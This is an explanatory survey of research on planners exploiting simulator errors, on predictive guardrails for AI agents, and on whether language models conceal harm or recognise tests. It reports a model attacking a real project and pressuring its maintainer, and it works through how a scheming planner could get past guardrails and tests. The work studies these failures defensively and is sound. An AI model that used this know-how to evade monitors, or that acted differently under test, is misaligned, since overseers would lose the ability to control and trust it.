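A proof that covers every possible outcome holds for any planner, but few simulators have one. Researchers have learned more about the rest by running ordinary search programs on them and comparing the predictions with what actually happened. These programs have no information about where the simulator is wrong, so the results show how far search goes wrong without that knowledge. The experiments also test repairs, only some of which would still work against a planner that knew about them and tried to get around them.

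### Evolved designs that profited from bugs

The oldest examples come from evolutionary computation, in which a program makes random changes to a population of designs, scores each one in a simulator and copies the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of unexpected results, several involving faults in simulated physics.

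In the 1990s Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could swim. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, using a simple method that built up errors when body parts moved quickly. Creatures that rapidly twitched small parts gained energy from these errors and swam at impossible speeds. Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer steps for robots with fewer cells. Selection favoured robots with only a few cells. Their undersides sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed them back out, and the resulting vibration moved the robots along the ground.

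Robert Feldt's case is closer to a harmful plan that passes a safety check. In 1997 he evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and programs scored lower if they put stress on the aircraft or the pilot. Some programs applied a force too large for the computer's number format, and the simulator recorded it as zero. These programs got perfect scores, although their braking would presumably have wrecked a real aircraft.

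Lehman and colleagues picked the best 32 stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that simulator exploitation happens but not how often.

### Jakobi's randomised simulator

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, accepted that every simulator has errors and tried to stop evolved robot controllers from relying on them. The builder first lists the features that the simulator models on reality and that are enough for the task. Each controller goes through several trials, and the simulator's other features, which are there only to make it run, change at random from one trial to the next. A controller that scores well every time can't be depending on them. The realistic features also vary a little between trials, so that controllers evolve to tolerate small inaccuracies.

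The variation has to be between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and his colleagues added the same extra noise to every trial. Some controllers evolved to use the noise and then failed on the real robot.

Jakobi tested the method on a small wheeled robot in a T-shaped maze. A light shone from one side of the corridor, and the robot had to remember which side and turn that way at the junction. His simulator, about 300 lines of code, replaced the junction with two separate corridors. It sent the robot down the first, then rotated it by 90 degrees and put it in the middle of the second. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so the simulator gave the sensors facing that stretch of wall high, low or random readings, depending on the trial. The evolved controllers worked in the real maze. The method also worked for a larger robot that had to tell a triangle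 from a square and steer towards the triangle.

According to Jakobi, the hardest part is identifying the features that have no basis in reality. His method also removes only plans whose success depends on a simulator error. Cutting the fresh air saves heat in the real building too, so that schedule would score well in every randomised version of the twin, and the walls would still get damp.

The randomisation does not have to be secret if the draw comes after the plan is fixed, as with randomly drawn test scenarios. But a hostile planner that had information about which features varied could still search for a harm that did not depend on any of them.

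### A longer search that produced worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured simulator exploitation in learned world models round by round, using unmodified models released by other researchers. In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. TwoRoom is a similar navigation task, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube to a target.

The planner receives a picture of the goal. The world model converts pictures into lists of numbers, called latent states, and predicts one new state for every block of five actions. A plan has five blocks. Its predicted cost is the distance between the last predicted state and the state for the goal picture. The planner looks for a low cost with the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

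1. Start with a broad probability distribution over action sequences.
2. Draw 300 sequences from it at random.
3. Run each sequence through the world model and record its predicted cost.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
5. Refit the distribution to those 30, so that it centres on their average.
6. Repeat from step 2. After 30 rounds, return the centre of the distribution as the plan.

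A sequence can survive step 4 because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost. Step 5 then makes both kinds more common in the next round, so the optimizer's curse is repeated 30 times in a row.

Tian and colleagues executed the plan from every round in the task's own simulator, which stood in for reality. On 148 Wall problems, the success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, so anyone checking only the world model's predictions would have seen steady progress. The decline was smaller on the other tasks, from 68 to 64 per cent on Cube and from 80 to 77 per cent on TwoRoom.

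Much of the damage does not show in these averages, because the planner solves some problems in late rounds while it loses working plans for others. In at least one round, it had a working plan for 122 of the 148 Wall problems. By the last round it had replaced 64 of those plans, or 52 per cent, with plans that failed. In all 61 cases where the researchers could compare the two plans, the model gave the failing plan the lower cost.

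They repeated this count for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used a second planner, MPPI, which takes an average of all its candidates, weighted towards those with a low predicted cost. Seven combinations lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent. The world model that did so badly on Wall lost nothing on two other tasks with the same planner, so the absence of losses on one task is poor evidence of how a world model will do on another.

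The researchers traced the Wall failures to a mistake in the training data. In the pictures, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both, and predicted only half the true change in position for each action. Its error on held-out data still looked normal. The search settled on plans with oversized actions that exploited this mistake, although nothing in the planner represented it. After the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, the planner lost only 5 per cent of the problems it had solved, and its final success rate rose to 82 per cent.

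Tian and colleagues call a plan "adversarial" if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't, borrowing the word from research on image classifiers. In their illustration, a computer adjusts a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier is 99 per cent confident that the image shows a tabby cat. Their experiments involved no adversary, and the planner's only objective was to reach the goal. In the terms used for the building, blind search produced the failing plans. A saboteur with the same world model could deliberately choose among the same errors.

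### Failures that the predictions do not reveal

Tian and colleagues tested whether failing plans look odd in the preview, which could help a judge spot them. They used problems that the planner had already solved once, where each later plan either still worked or had started to fail. They measured how often a warning score would rate a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one, which would happen half the time by chance.

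The predicted cost was right 51 per cent of the time on Wall and 55 per cent on Cube. The distance between the predicted final state and the nearest training picture was right slightly less than half the time on both. The best of several other measures of novelty reached 56 per cent on Wall and 63 per cent on Cube. These scores are poor because the search has already selected every plan because its predicted result looks like success. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had predicted endings as close to the training data as a real picture would be.

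The actions were slightly more informative. On Wall, failing plans often contained larger actions than any in the training data, and this warning sign was correct at most 63 per cent of the time. On Cube, most of the actions were ordinary and only their combination caused the model's errors, so the same sign was correct at most 56 per cent of the time.

### The round-trip check

Unlike an image optimised to fool a classifier, a plan comes with a list of actions that can be checked against its predicted states. Tian and colleagues train a small network on real data to estimate, from two consecutive states, what the agent did in between. They then apply it to the predicted states and compare its estimates with the planned actions. For example, if the planned steps add up to 10 units to the right but the network's estimates add up to only 5, the planner gives the plan a lower score.

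The network estimates only the sum of the five actions in each block, because many different blocks lead from one state to the same next state. For example, three steps right and one step left end in the same place as two steps right. On TwoRoom the network estimated the sums almost perfectly, but for single actions it did no better than always guessing the average.

The planner then ranks its candidates by a combined score:

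$$\hat{c} + \lambda r, \qquad r = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5}\big\|g(\hat{z}_{t-1}, \hat{z}_t) - s_t\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the predicted cost, $\hat{z}_{t-1}$ and $\hat{z}_t$ are the predicted states before and after block $t$, $g$ is the network's estimate of the summed actions, and $s_t$ is the actual sum in the plan. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a mismatch counts. The planner ranks a working plan above a failing one if $\lambda$ times the failing plan's extra mismatch exceeds that plan's advantage in predicted cost.

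On Wall, the check raised the final success rate from 39 to 76 per cent, although the model still contained the error about positions. The check added at most about 3 per cent to the planning time. With a different world model and the MPPI planner, it raised success on Wall from 56 to 94 per cent. The table compares the check with other changes to the cross-entropy planner.

| Change to the planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
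|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Twice as many rounds | 28% | 64% | 75% |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% | 59% | 76% |
| Actions kept within the range of the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Early stopping | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five predictors | 61% | not reported | not reported |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

The researchers also measured what share of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. Without the check, the share on Wall fell from 85 per cent at round 10 to 44 per cent at round 20, so by then the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors. With the check, it was still 80 per cent at round 20. Where the search had not been losing many problems, the check brought no significant gain, and success on one pushing task fell from 67 to 52 per cent.

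The check depends on a cooperative planner, because it works by changing what the search looks for. An untrusted planner could run any search and hand over only the result. The judge could still calculate the mismatch for the finished plan, but Tian and colleagues designed the check to rank candidates for the same problem and didn't test it as a verdict on a single plan. They also note that attacks designed against a particular detector or defence can bypass it. None of their planners tried to bypass the check, so the improvement to 76 per cent is evidence only about blind search.

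The check also can't detect a harm that doesn't appear in the predicted states. In the building, the damper settings and the predicted temperatures are fully consistent with each other while the walls get wet.

### Predictions that agree with each other

A judge could also check whether several predictions from the same model are consistent with each other. *IMPLY* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) shows the limits of this check. A puck hits an object at several speeds, and a model predicts how far the object slides each time. Each predicted distance limits what the object's mass and friction could be. *IMPLY* finds the single pair of mass and friction values that best fits all the predictions, and measures inconsistency by the mismatch that remains.

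A stand-in model ignored the object and always predicted a typical slide. Its inconsistency score was 0.006, almost the same as the 0.005 for a model with the true physics, because its predictions all described the same imaginary object. A second test added two observed slides of the actual object and required one mass and friction to explain both the predictions and the observations. The stand-in's score rose to 0.165, while the accurate model's rose only to 0.006.

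A trained world model had the same problem. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with an object's true behaviour when the researchers gave it two observed pushes of that object, and 0.05 when they gave it another object's pushes. Scoring by consistency alone favoured the right evidence for 52 per cent of objects, close to chance, while the version tied to observations did so for 73 per cent.

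Checking the model against observations doesn't require secrecy, as long as the planner can't alter the observations. But the check covers only a few known cases, so the model may still be wrong about an unusual plan. It also works only for quantities the model predicts. A digital twin without a moisture variable, for example, can't be checked against a moisture reading from the wall.

### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

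Engineers often train several models on the same data and treat disagreement among them as a sign that they are extrapolating. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a common way to use such an ensemble, in which the planner subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{r}(s,a)$ is the predicted reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, $u$ is the amount of disagreement and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. The penalty could help when a twin models moisture but its records never go below one-fifth fresh air. Five such twins would probably disagree about a schedule with one-tenth fresh air, and the penalty would lower that schedule's score. If none of the five has a moisture variable, they will all approve the damp schedule.

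On Wall, the ensemble penalty reached 61 per cent, better than no repair but well below the round-trip check. If the predictors all learned from the same faulty position records, they would make the same mistake, so their agreement would be little evidence that they were right.

Disagreement can also become a poor predictor of error where a search is most likely to need it. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared five versions of a world model for a simulated running animal. Disagreement among the versions correlated with their actual error at 0.68 for actions like those of a trained controller, but at 0.03 for random actions. Adding a measure of distance from the training data improved the warning for this type of model, but for two other types, the combined score ranked errors slightly worse than disagreement alone.

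A judge who relies on disagreement could also become more confident as a long preview becomes less accurate. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) had a widely used kind of world model predict 50 steps ahead on four simulated control tasks. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar situation, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level for familiar ones, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. They found evidence that the predictions drift back towards situations common in training, whatever the body would actually do. The models also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator.

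A hostile planner that knew about an ensemble could favor harmful plans on which the models agree. Hiding some of the models from the planner makes this harder, but it doesn't help if all the models leave out the same harm. Wang and colleagues recommend that layers of protection draw on partly independent evidence, since a safety filter that uses the same faulty camera feed or map as the planner can repeat the planner's mistakes. For the building, that would mean adding a model built from moisture data instead of a sixth temperature model.

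### Limits on the search

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a short result that explains when limiting a search helps. Let $\hat{D}(u)$ be the predicted cost of plan $u$ and $D(u)$ its true cost. Let $g$ be the largest difference between the two over all the plans that the planner may consider. If $\hat{u}$ has the lowest predicted cost and $u^*$ is really the best plan, then

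$$D(\hat{u}) \;\le\; \hat{D}(\hat{u}) + g \;\le\; \hat{D}(u^*) + g \;\le\; D(u^*) + 2g.$$

The middle step holds because no plan has a lower predicted cost than $\hat{u}$. The other two steps replace a true cost with a predicted one, or the reverse, and each adds at most $g$. The true cost of the chosen plan is therefore at most $2g$ higher than that of the best plan.

One badly underestimated plan is enough to make $g$ large, even when the average error on the training data is low. Vakalis found a case of this kind among five released sizes of one world model. The largest model predicted rewards about as well as any of the others, but it made the biggest errors in predicting what actions would do, and planning with it failed badly.

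Restricting the planner to a smaller set of plans can reduce $g$. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) has the planner draw its first candidates from roughly the same distribution as the training data, which limits the model's error on them. That limit no longer applies directly once the planner refits its distribution. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) instead adjusts the actions after the search to keep them within permitted values. The experiments on Wall and Cube show that such restrictions can help but still allow misleading combinations of ordinary actions.

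Unlike the other repairs, a limit on the permitted plans also works against a hostile planner. The first step of the proof shows that any permitted plan's true cost is at most its predicted cost plus $g$, however the plan was chosen. If the judge approves only permitted plans with a predicted cost below some threshold, the true cost of an approved plan is below that threshold plus $g$, even if a saboteur picked it. This holds even if the planner knows the rule, because the judge can check whether a finished plan obeys it.

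Early stopping gives no such protection, because nobody can tell from a finished schedule how long the planner searched. And $g$ has to cover the harm in question. If the true cost of a schedule includes damage to the walls and the twin has no moisture variable, $g$ is at least the cost of the worst damp that a permitted schedule could cause.

### Organisms that played dead

One case in the collection by Lehman and colleagues looks like deliberate concealment, although no part of the system could have intended it. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

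The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and to copy quickly everywhere else. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but copying rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the tasks that speed up copying only some of the time. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs them half the time, and so has an even chance of passing. The coding assistant that faces a single test it can't recognise also does best by misbehaving with a probability of one half.

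The organisms had no beliefs about the test. Each round of deletion left only the fast copiers that the test had missed, and the survivors' behaviour came to depend on whether they were in the test. A search that starts with no information about a check can adapt to it if the results repeatedly determine which candidates survive. A building planner that learns from rejected schedules can adapt to its check in the same way.

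For his final fix, Ofria tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment, instead of in a separate test, and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. The nearest equivalent in the building is a moisture sensor inside the wall.

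## Experiments on how well world models foresee harm

The world models in the Wall and Cube experiments predicted where an agent or a cube would end up, but they weren't used to predict whether the result was harmful. A newer safeguard, the predictive guardrail, uses a language model as a simulator for this purpose. Before each action an AI agent takes, such as running a command or submitting a web form, the model predicts the consequences in words. If they break a safety rule, the guardrail blocks the action.

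### How a predictive guardrail works

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can't get a program to run, so it changes the computer's own version of Python. This fixes the immediate problem, but other software depends on the old version, and repairing the damage may mean reinstalling the whole system. A safeguard that judges only how the action looks now would probably allow it.

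Their guardrail handles each step as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A language model receives the proposal, a description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, its last few steps and a list of safety policies.
3. The model predicts the next screen, and separately predicts how the action will affect the rest of the task.
4. It lists the policies that these consequences would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
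5. If the score is low enough, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives the predictions and the reasons, revises its plan and tries again.

The longer-term prediction is a single judgement made from the current step, because simulating many steps tends to drift from reality. The same language model both simulates and judges, so one misunderstanding can make both the prediction and the verdict wrong.

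Chen and colleagues tested the guardrail on a GPT-4o agent. On 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, the guardrail raised the share of runs that broke no policy from 87 to 99 per cent. On WASP, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in web pages, the share rose from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent. The agent also completed more tasks, because the feedback helped it find safer ways to do them.

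These results provide little evidence about delayed harm, the main reason for predicting ahead. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent followed the policies 93.2 per cent of the time without the guardrail. The published percentages imply that there were 44 such tasks, so the guardrail's improvement to 100 per cent comes from three of them. A general safety instruction in the agent's prompt also raised this to 100 per cent, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks.

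### Three degrees of reliance on prediction

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined how much the predictions themselves contribute by comparing three arrangements. With no prediction, the agent acts on its own judgement. With optional prediction, it can consult a predictor but may ignore the answer. With blocking, the predictor checks proposed actions before they run, and the agent must revise any that the predictor rejects. The study tested four language models as the agent, and in the main experiments the same model also served as the predictor.

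*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) supplied the digital test, a set of 210 office-style tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. The requests are harmless, but each task includes tools or records that the agent has no permission to use. An agent can return a correct answer after opening files it should not have seen, so the safety score relies on logs that the agent cannot alter, which record its tool calls, file access and messages.

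The household test comes from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and has 161 simulated scenarios containing 388 risks. It checks safety during the task as well as at the end. A robot that puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate fails the test, even though everything looks clean at the end. A preview that showed only the final state would miss this kind of harm.

In the table, the digital score runs from 0 to 100, and the household figure is the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and demonstrably passed the safety checks.

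| Agent | Digital safety: no prediction | Optional | Blocking | Household safe success: no prediction | Optional | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

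Blocking made all four agents safer on the digital tasks. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 76.81 to 85.10, while its task completion score fell by only about one point. GLM-5.3-Flash's completion score fell further, from 85.7 to 77.3. On the household tasks, blocking helped only Gemini-3.7-Flash. Qwen3.5-27B's rate of confirmed safe success stayed at about 22 to 23 per cent, equivalent to 37 scenarios without prediction and 36 with blocking.

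One possible reason is that a guardrail can stop a dangerous action but cannot carry out a missing one. About three-quarters of the household risks call for a safety step after the risky action, such as turning the stove off after cooking. Turning the stove on is a normal part of the task, so a guardrail would probably allow it, and if the agent then forgets the stove, there may be no later action to block. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that guard models mostly check whether an agent is doing something forbidden. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, checking actions one by one tends to miss harmful omissions. For example, a heating schedule could reduce the fresh air for one cold night, which is harmless, but never increase it again.

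Blocking also used more tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It used 6.31 times as many as running the agent alone on the digital tasks, and 3.15 times as many on the household tasks. The trade-off between safety and task completion remained when a different model made the predictions. When Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked Qwen3.5-27B's digital work, safety rose by three or four points and completion fell by one to three.

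### Good accuracy and missed risks

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recorded runs, where they already knew which actions had broken a rule. Each predictor received the run up to some point, plus the next proposed action, and predicted whether that action, or one a few steps later, would be risky. The digital test covered six actions and the household test three.

At longer horizons, several predictors detected a much smaller share of the risky actions, even though their overall accuracy held up. This can happen because most actions are harmless. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a predictor flags two of them and raises no false alarms. It classifies 92 per cent of the actions correctly but catches only 20 per cent of the risks. If it flags just one risky action at a longer horizon, its accuracy falls only to 91 per cent, but it catches just 10 per cent of the risks.

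The decline was not steady for every model, and some household results recovered at the third action. Still, the pattern suggests that a guardrail's foresight weakens without a clear cutoff. The building's two-day preview stops at a known time, so a judge knows it leaves out any later effects. A language model still gives verdicts on later actions, and its good average accuracy can hide how often it misses a risk. Wang and colleagues recommend asking whether a prediction error changes a safety decision, such as which plans are feasible or which looks safest, instead of treating all errors as equally important.

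The predictors' results also depended on which rules they had. Some household predictors with good overall accuracy missed many risks when they had only general safety advice or rules from other tasks. Giving them the full rules for the task could help. A predictor without the relevant rule might predict an event correctly but not classify it as a violation, so some of these misses may be due to incomplete rules rather than inaccurate predictions.

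Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, tried to improve foresight by training a guard to write a summary of what would happen next and then judge whether it was safe. Averaged over three benchmarks, unsafe behaviour got past the guard in 28.0 per cent of cases when it could see only the first quarter of a run, and in 7.2 per cent when it could follow the whole run. When the researchers replaced the guard's forecast with a true summary of the future, the failure rate fell only from 7.2 to 5.2 per cent, so better simulation would not have stopped most of the harm that had been getting through.

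A model that predicts failures accurately in recorded runs can make an agent worse when it is allowed to intervene. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* describes a language model that, given a failing case and a successful one, rates the failing case as riskier 94 per cent of the time. Its interventions cut one agent's performance by 26 percentage points and made almost no difference to another's.

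### Wrong feedback and real trials

Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback in the blocking arrangement to test whether agents use the content of a prediction. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks.

| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
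| Inverted prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a real trial | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The unrelated-text condition kept the guardrail's usual decisions about whether to block but replaced the reason given to the agent with an irrelevant remark. The agent's safety still went up, so being refused was enough to reduce its violations even when it wasn't told what the danger was. But Gemini-3.7-Flash's safety and completion both fell when it lost the explanation.

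Inverting the prediction reversed both the guardrail's decision and its explanation, so it tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. The safety score was 90.1, the highest in the table, but the completion score fell to 13.7. This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless. A guardrail that blocks them stops nearly all the work, and an agent that does very little breaks few rules. Under inverted feedback, Gemini-3.7-Flash got a perfect safety score and a completion score of 4.7.

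A drop in violations is therefore poor evidence that a guardrail can predict harm, because a guardrail with its judgements reversed can produce the same drop. Liu and colleagues account for this in their benchmark's overall score, which multiplies safety by a figure based mainly on completion. A rough version of that score, calculated from only the two columns in the table, is 70 with normal predictions, 64 with no guardrail and 12 with inverted predictions.

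In the last condition, the researchers replaced prediction with a real trial, running each proposed action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and checking what it did. This raised Gemini-3.7-Flash's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4, which suggests that wrong predictions had been lowering its score. For Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, safety scores were slightly lower with real trials than with predictions, and violations continued later in the runs.

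Real trials remove errors about what a single action does, but not the other blind spots. Each trial ends after one action and reveals only what the available checks can detect. Even in an exact copy of the building, the walls would still be dry after an hour with the dampers nearly closed, because damp takes weeks to develop. The agent can also make a bad choice later, whatever the trial showed.

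One household run shows how a correctly foreseen harm can still happen. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the pour and returned an instruction to switch the strip off, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor's output still mentioned the live strip but rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The pour went ahead and failed the safety check. The error was in the risk rating, since the predictor had described the danger.

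### Agents that ignore or misread the simulator

When the predictor was optional, the agents used it at least once in 25 to 47 per cent of the digital runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20 per cent of the recorded outcomes were corrections from unsafe to safe. On the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never used the predictor.

Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to act. In one digital run, an agent drafted a compliance report and asked for a prediction before filing it. The predictor found no personal data in the report and no improper access, so the agent filed it unchanged. The benchmark's evaluator then recorded a violation of an access rule. A prediction that misses a risk can do harm by giving an agent or a human judge a reason to stop checking.

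Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, studied the same problem using an accurate simulator. Nine models played simple games, found their way through rooms or controlled a robot arm. Before acting, they could try any move in an exact copy of the environment. With this option, average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for the other two.

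GPT-5 used the simulator in about 21 per cent of these tasks, while Llama-4-Maverick used it almost every time and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 per cent. Simulation sometimes helped, as when GPT-5's success rate at crossing a frozen lake without falling in rose from 77 to 89 per cent. But agents often misread the results or kept replanning without making progress, and requiring them to simulate before every action lowered average performance further.

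Qian and colleagues gave agents a separate set of questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. The agents tended to use the generator to confirm a single guess. If the guess was wrong, the generator could produce a convincing picture of the wrong answer. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possible answers and comparing them.

The newest of these models is GPT-5, and newer agents may use simulators better. But the low rate of corrections in Zhao and colleagues' later experiments suggests that the problem persisted.

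### Agents with nothing to hide

None of these researchers trained an agent to hide harm from the predictor. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume a non-malicious agent, which might reason badly or follow instructions an attacker has planted. The digital tasks start from harmless requests, and Qian and colleagues' agents were only trying to win games or complete other simple tasks. The failure rates therefore do not measure how a predictive guardrail would perform against a planner that deliberately hides harm.

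A scheming planner could choose its actions to suit the guardrail's weaknesses. Resubmitting plans would help it, as it does with random test scenarios. If a guardrail catches 80 per cent of harmful plans, at least one of five independent attempts will get through 67 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues' guardrail also gives reasons for each rejection, which the planner could learn from. And if the planner and the predictor are the same language model, as in most of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the planner could estimate the verdict before submitting a plan.

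To test for deliberate concealment, researchers would have to let an attacker study the guardrail and adapt to it. Wang and colleagues argue that testing a fixed attack against a fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness against such an attacker. *False Prophets* (2026) found that world models used to screen an agent's commands can be deliberately fooled, with failures in up to 95 per cent of test cases.

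## Experiments on whether language models knowingly conceal

The attacks on world models in *False Prophets* succeeded because someone set out to fool the model. A planner poses the same danger only if it tries to get a harmful plan past the simulator without anyone asking it to. That requires four things:

1. The planner foresees a harm that the simulator misses.
2. It knows what the simulator covers.
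3. It wants the harmful plan approved.
4. It hides its reasons from the people who approve the plan.

Deliberate concealment involves foresight, a wish for approval and hidden reasons. Formal definitions of intention combine several of these conditions in one counterfactual, but experimenters have mostly tested them separately. A planner without foresight is only searching blindly, and one that doesn't want approval is merely indifferent, so neither is concealing harm deliberately. If a planner doesn't hide its reasons, a judge can learn about the harm by asking or by reading its chain of thought, the text a language model writes to itself before it acts.

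### Harms that models recognise when asked

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real person's software project during a hacking exercise. The model tried to get malicious code into the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. It called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model could tell that they were real.

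An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs, the model resumed its task while a second model made up the responses, so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

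Once the summary contained about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do real harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also wrote more about possibly being in a test of its behaviour.

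These models can therefore foresee a harm when asked about it. It is less clear that they foresee it while they work, because the answers and the attacks come from separate runs. Depending on the model, they wrote about harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where they attacked. Mythos 5's attack rate also stayed the same as the evidence mounted, which is closer to indifference than to concealment, because a model that was concealing harm would pay attention to it, if only to judge whether anyone could see it.

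The experiment did not include a plan-checking simulator with a known gap. The models had to work out whether a person was real, whereas a planner that conceals harm from a simulator has to predict an effect, such as damp in a wall, better than the simulator does.

### Telling a test from real use

These studies measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested or is acting in a simulation. None of them tested whether a model knows what a particular simulator leaves out, which is a stronger kind of knowledge. A planner can recognise a digital twin without knowing that the twin has no moisture variable.

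In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used three measures on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They showed complete records of its runs to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. A monitor searched the acting model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model is graded or overseen.

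| Measure | Alignment tests | Real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy identifies the record as a test | at least 98.9% | 5.38% |
| Model writes that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 62–76% | 0.12% |

A fresh copy of GPT-5.2 recognised almost every test when asked to classify complete records of the runs, but the acting model wrote about being tested in at most about a quarter of them. Counting such statements can therefore greatly underestimate what a model is able to recognise. The acting model was working under different conditions, though, and may not have made the same judgement at the time.

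The theoretical limits on what an agent can get past repeated tests assume that it can't tell tests from real use. A hostile model that misbehaved only in situations this detector classified as real would misbehave in at most 1.1 per cent of tests and about 95 per cent of real uses. It would pass 100 tests about a third of the time, so its chance of passing them all and then misbehaving on its first real task would be about 31 per cent. The maximum for an agent that can't recognise tests is 0.37 per cent.

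Williams and colleagues made their tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. They took a user's conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. In these simulated deployments, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. The detector therefore classified at most about 14 per cent of the conversations as tests. The hostile model would have at best about a 0.3 per cent chance of getting through three such tests.

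The method also forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Over all 20 kinds, however, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

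The largest error was for a small deception in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. A simulation can also miss rare failures, since one million simulated conversations have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

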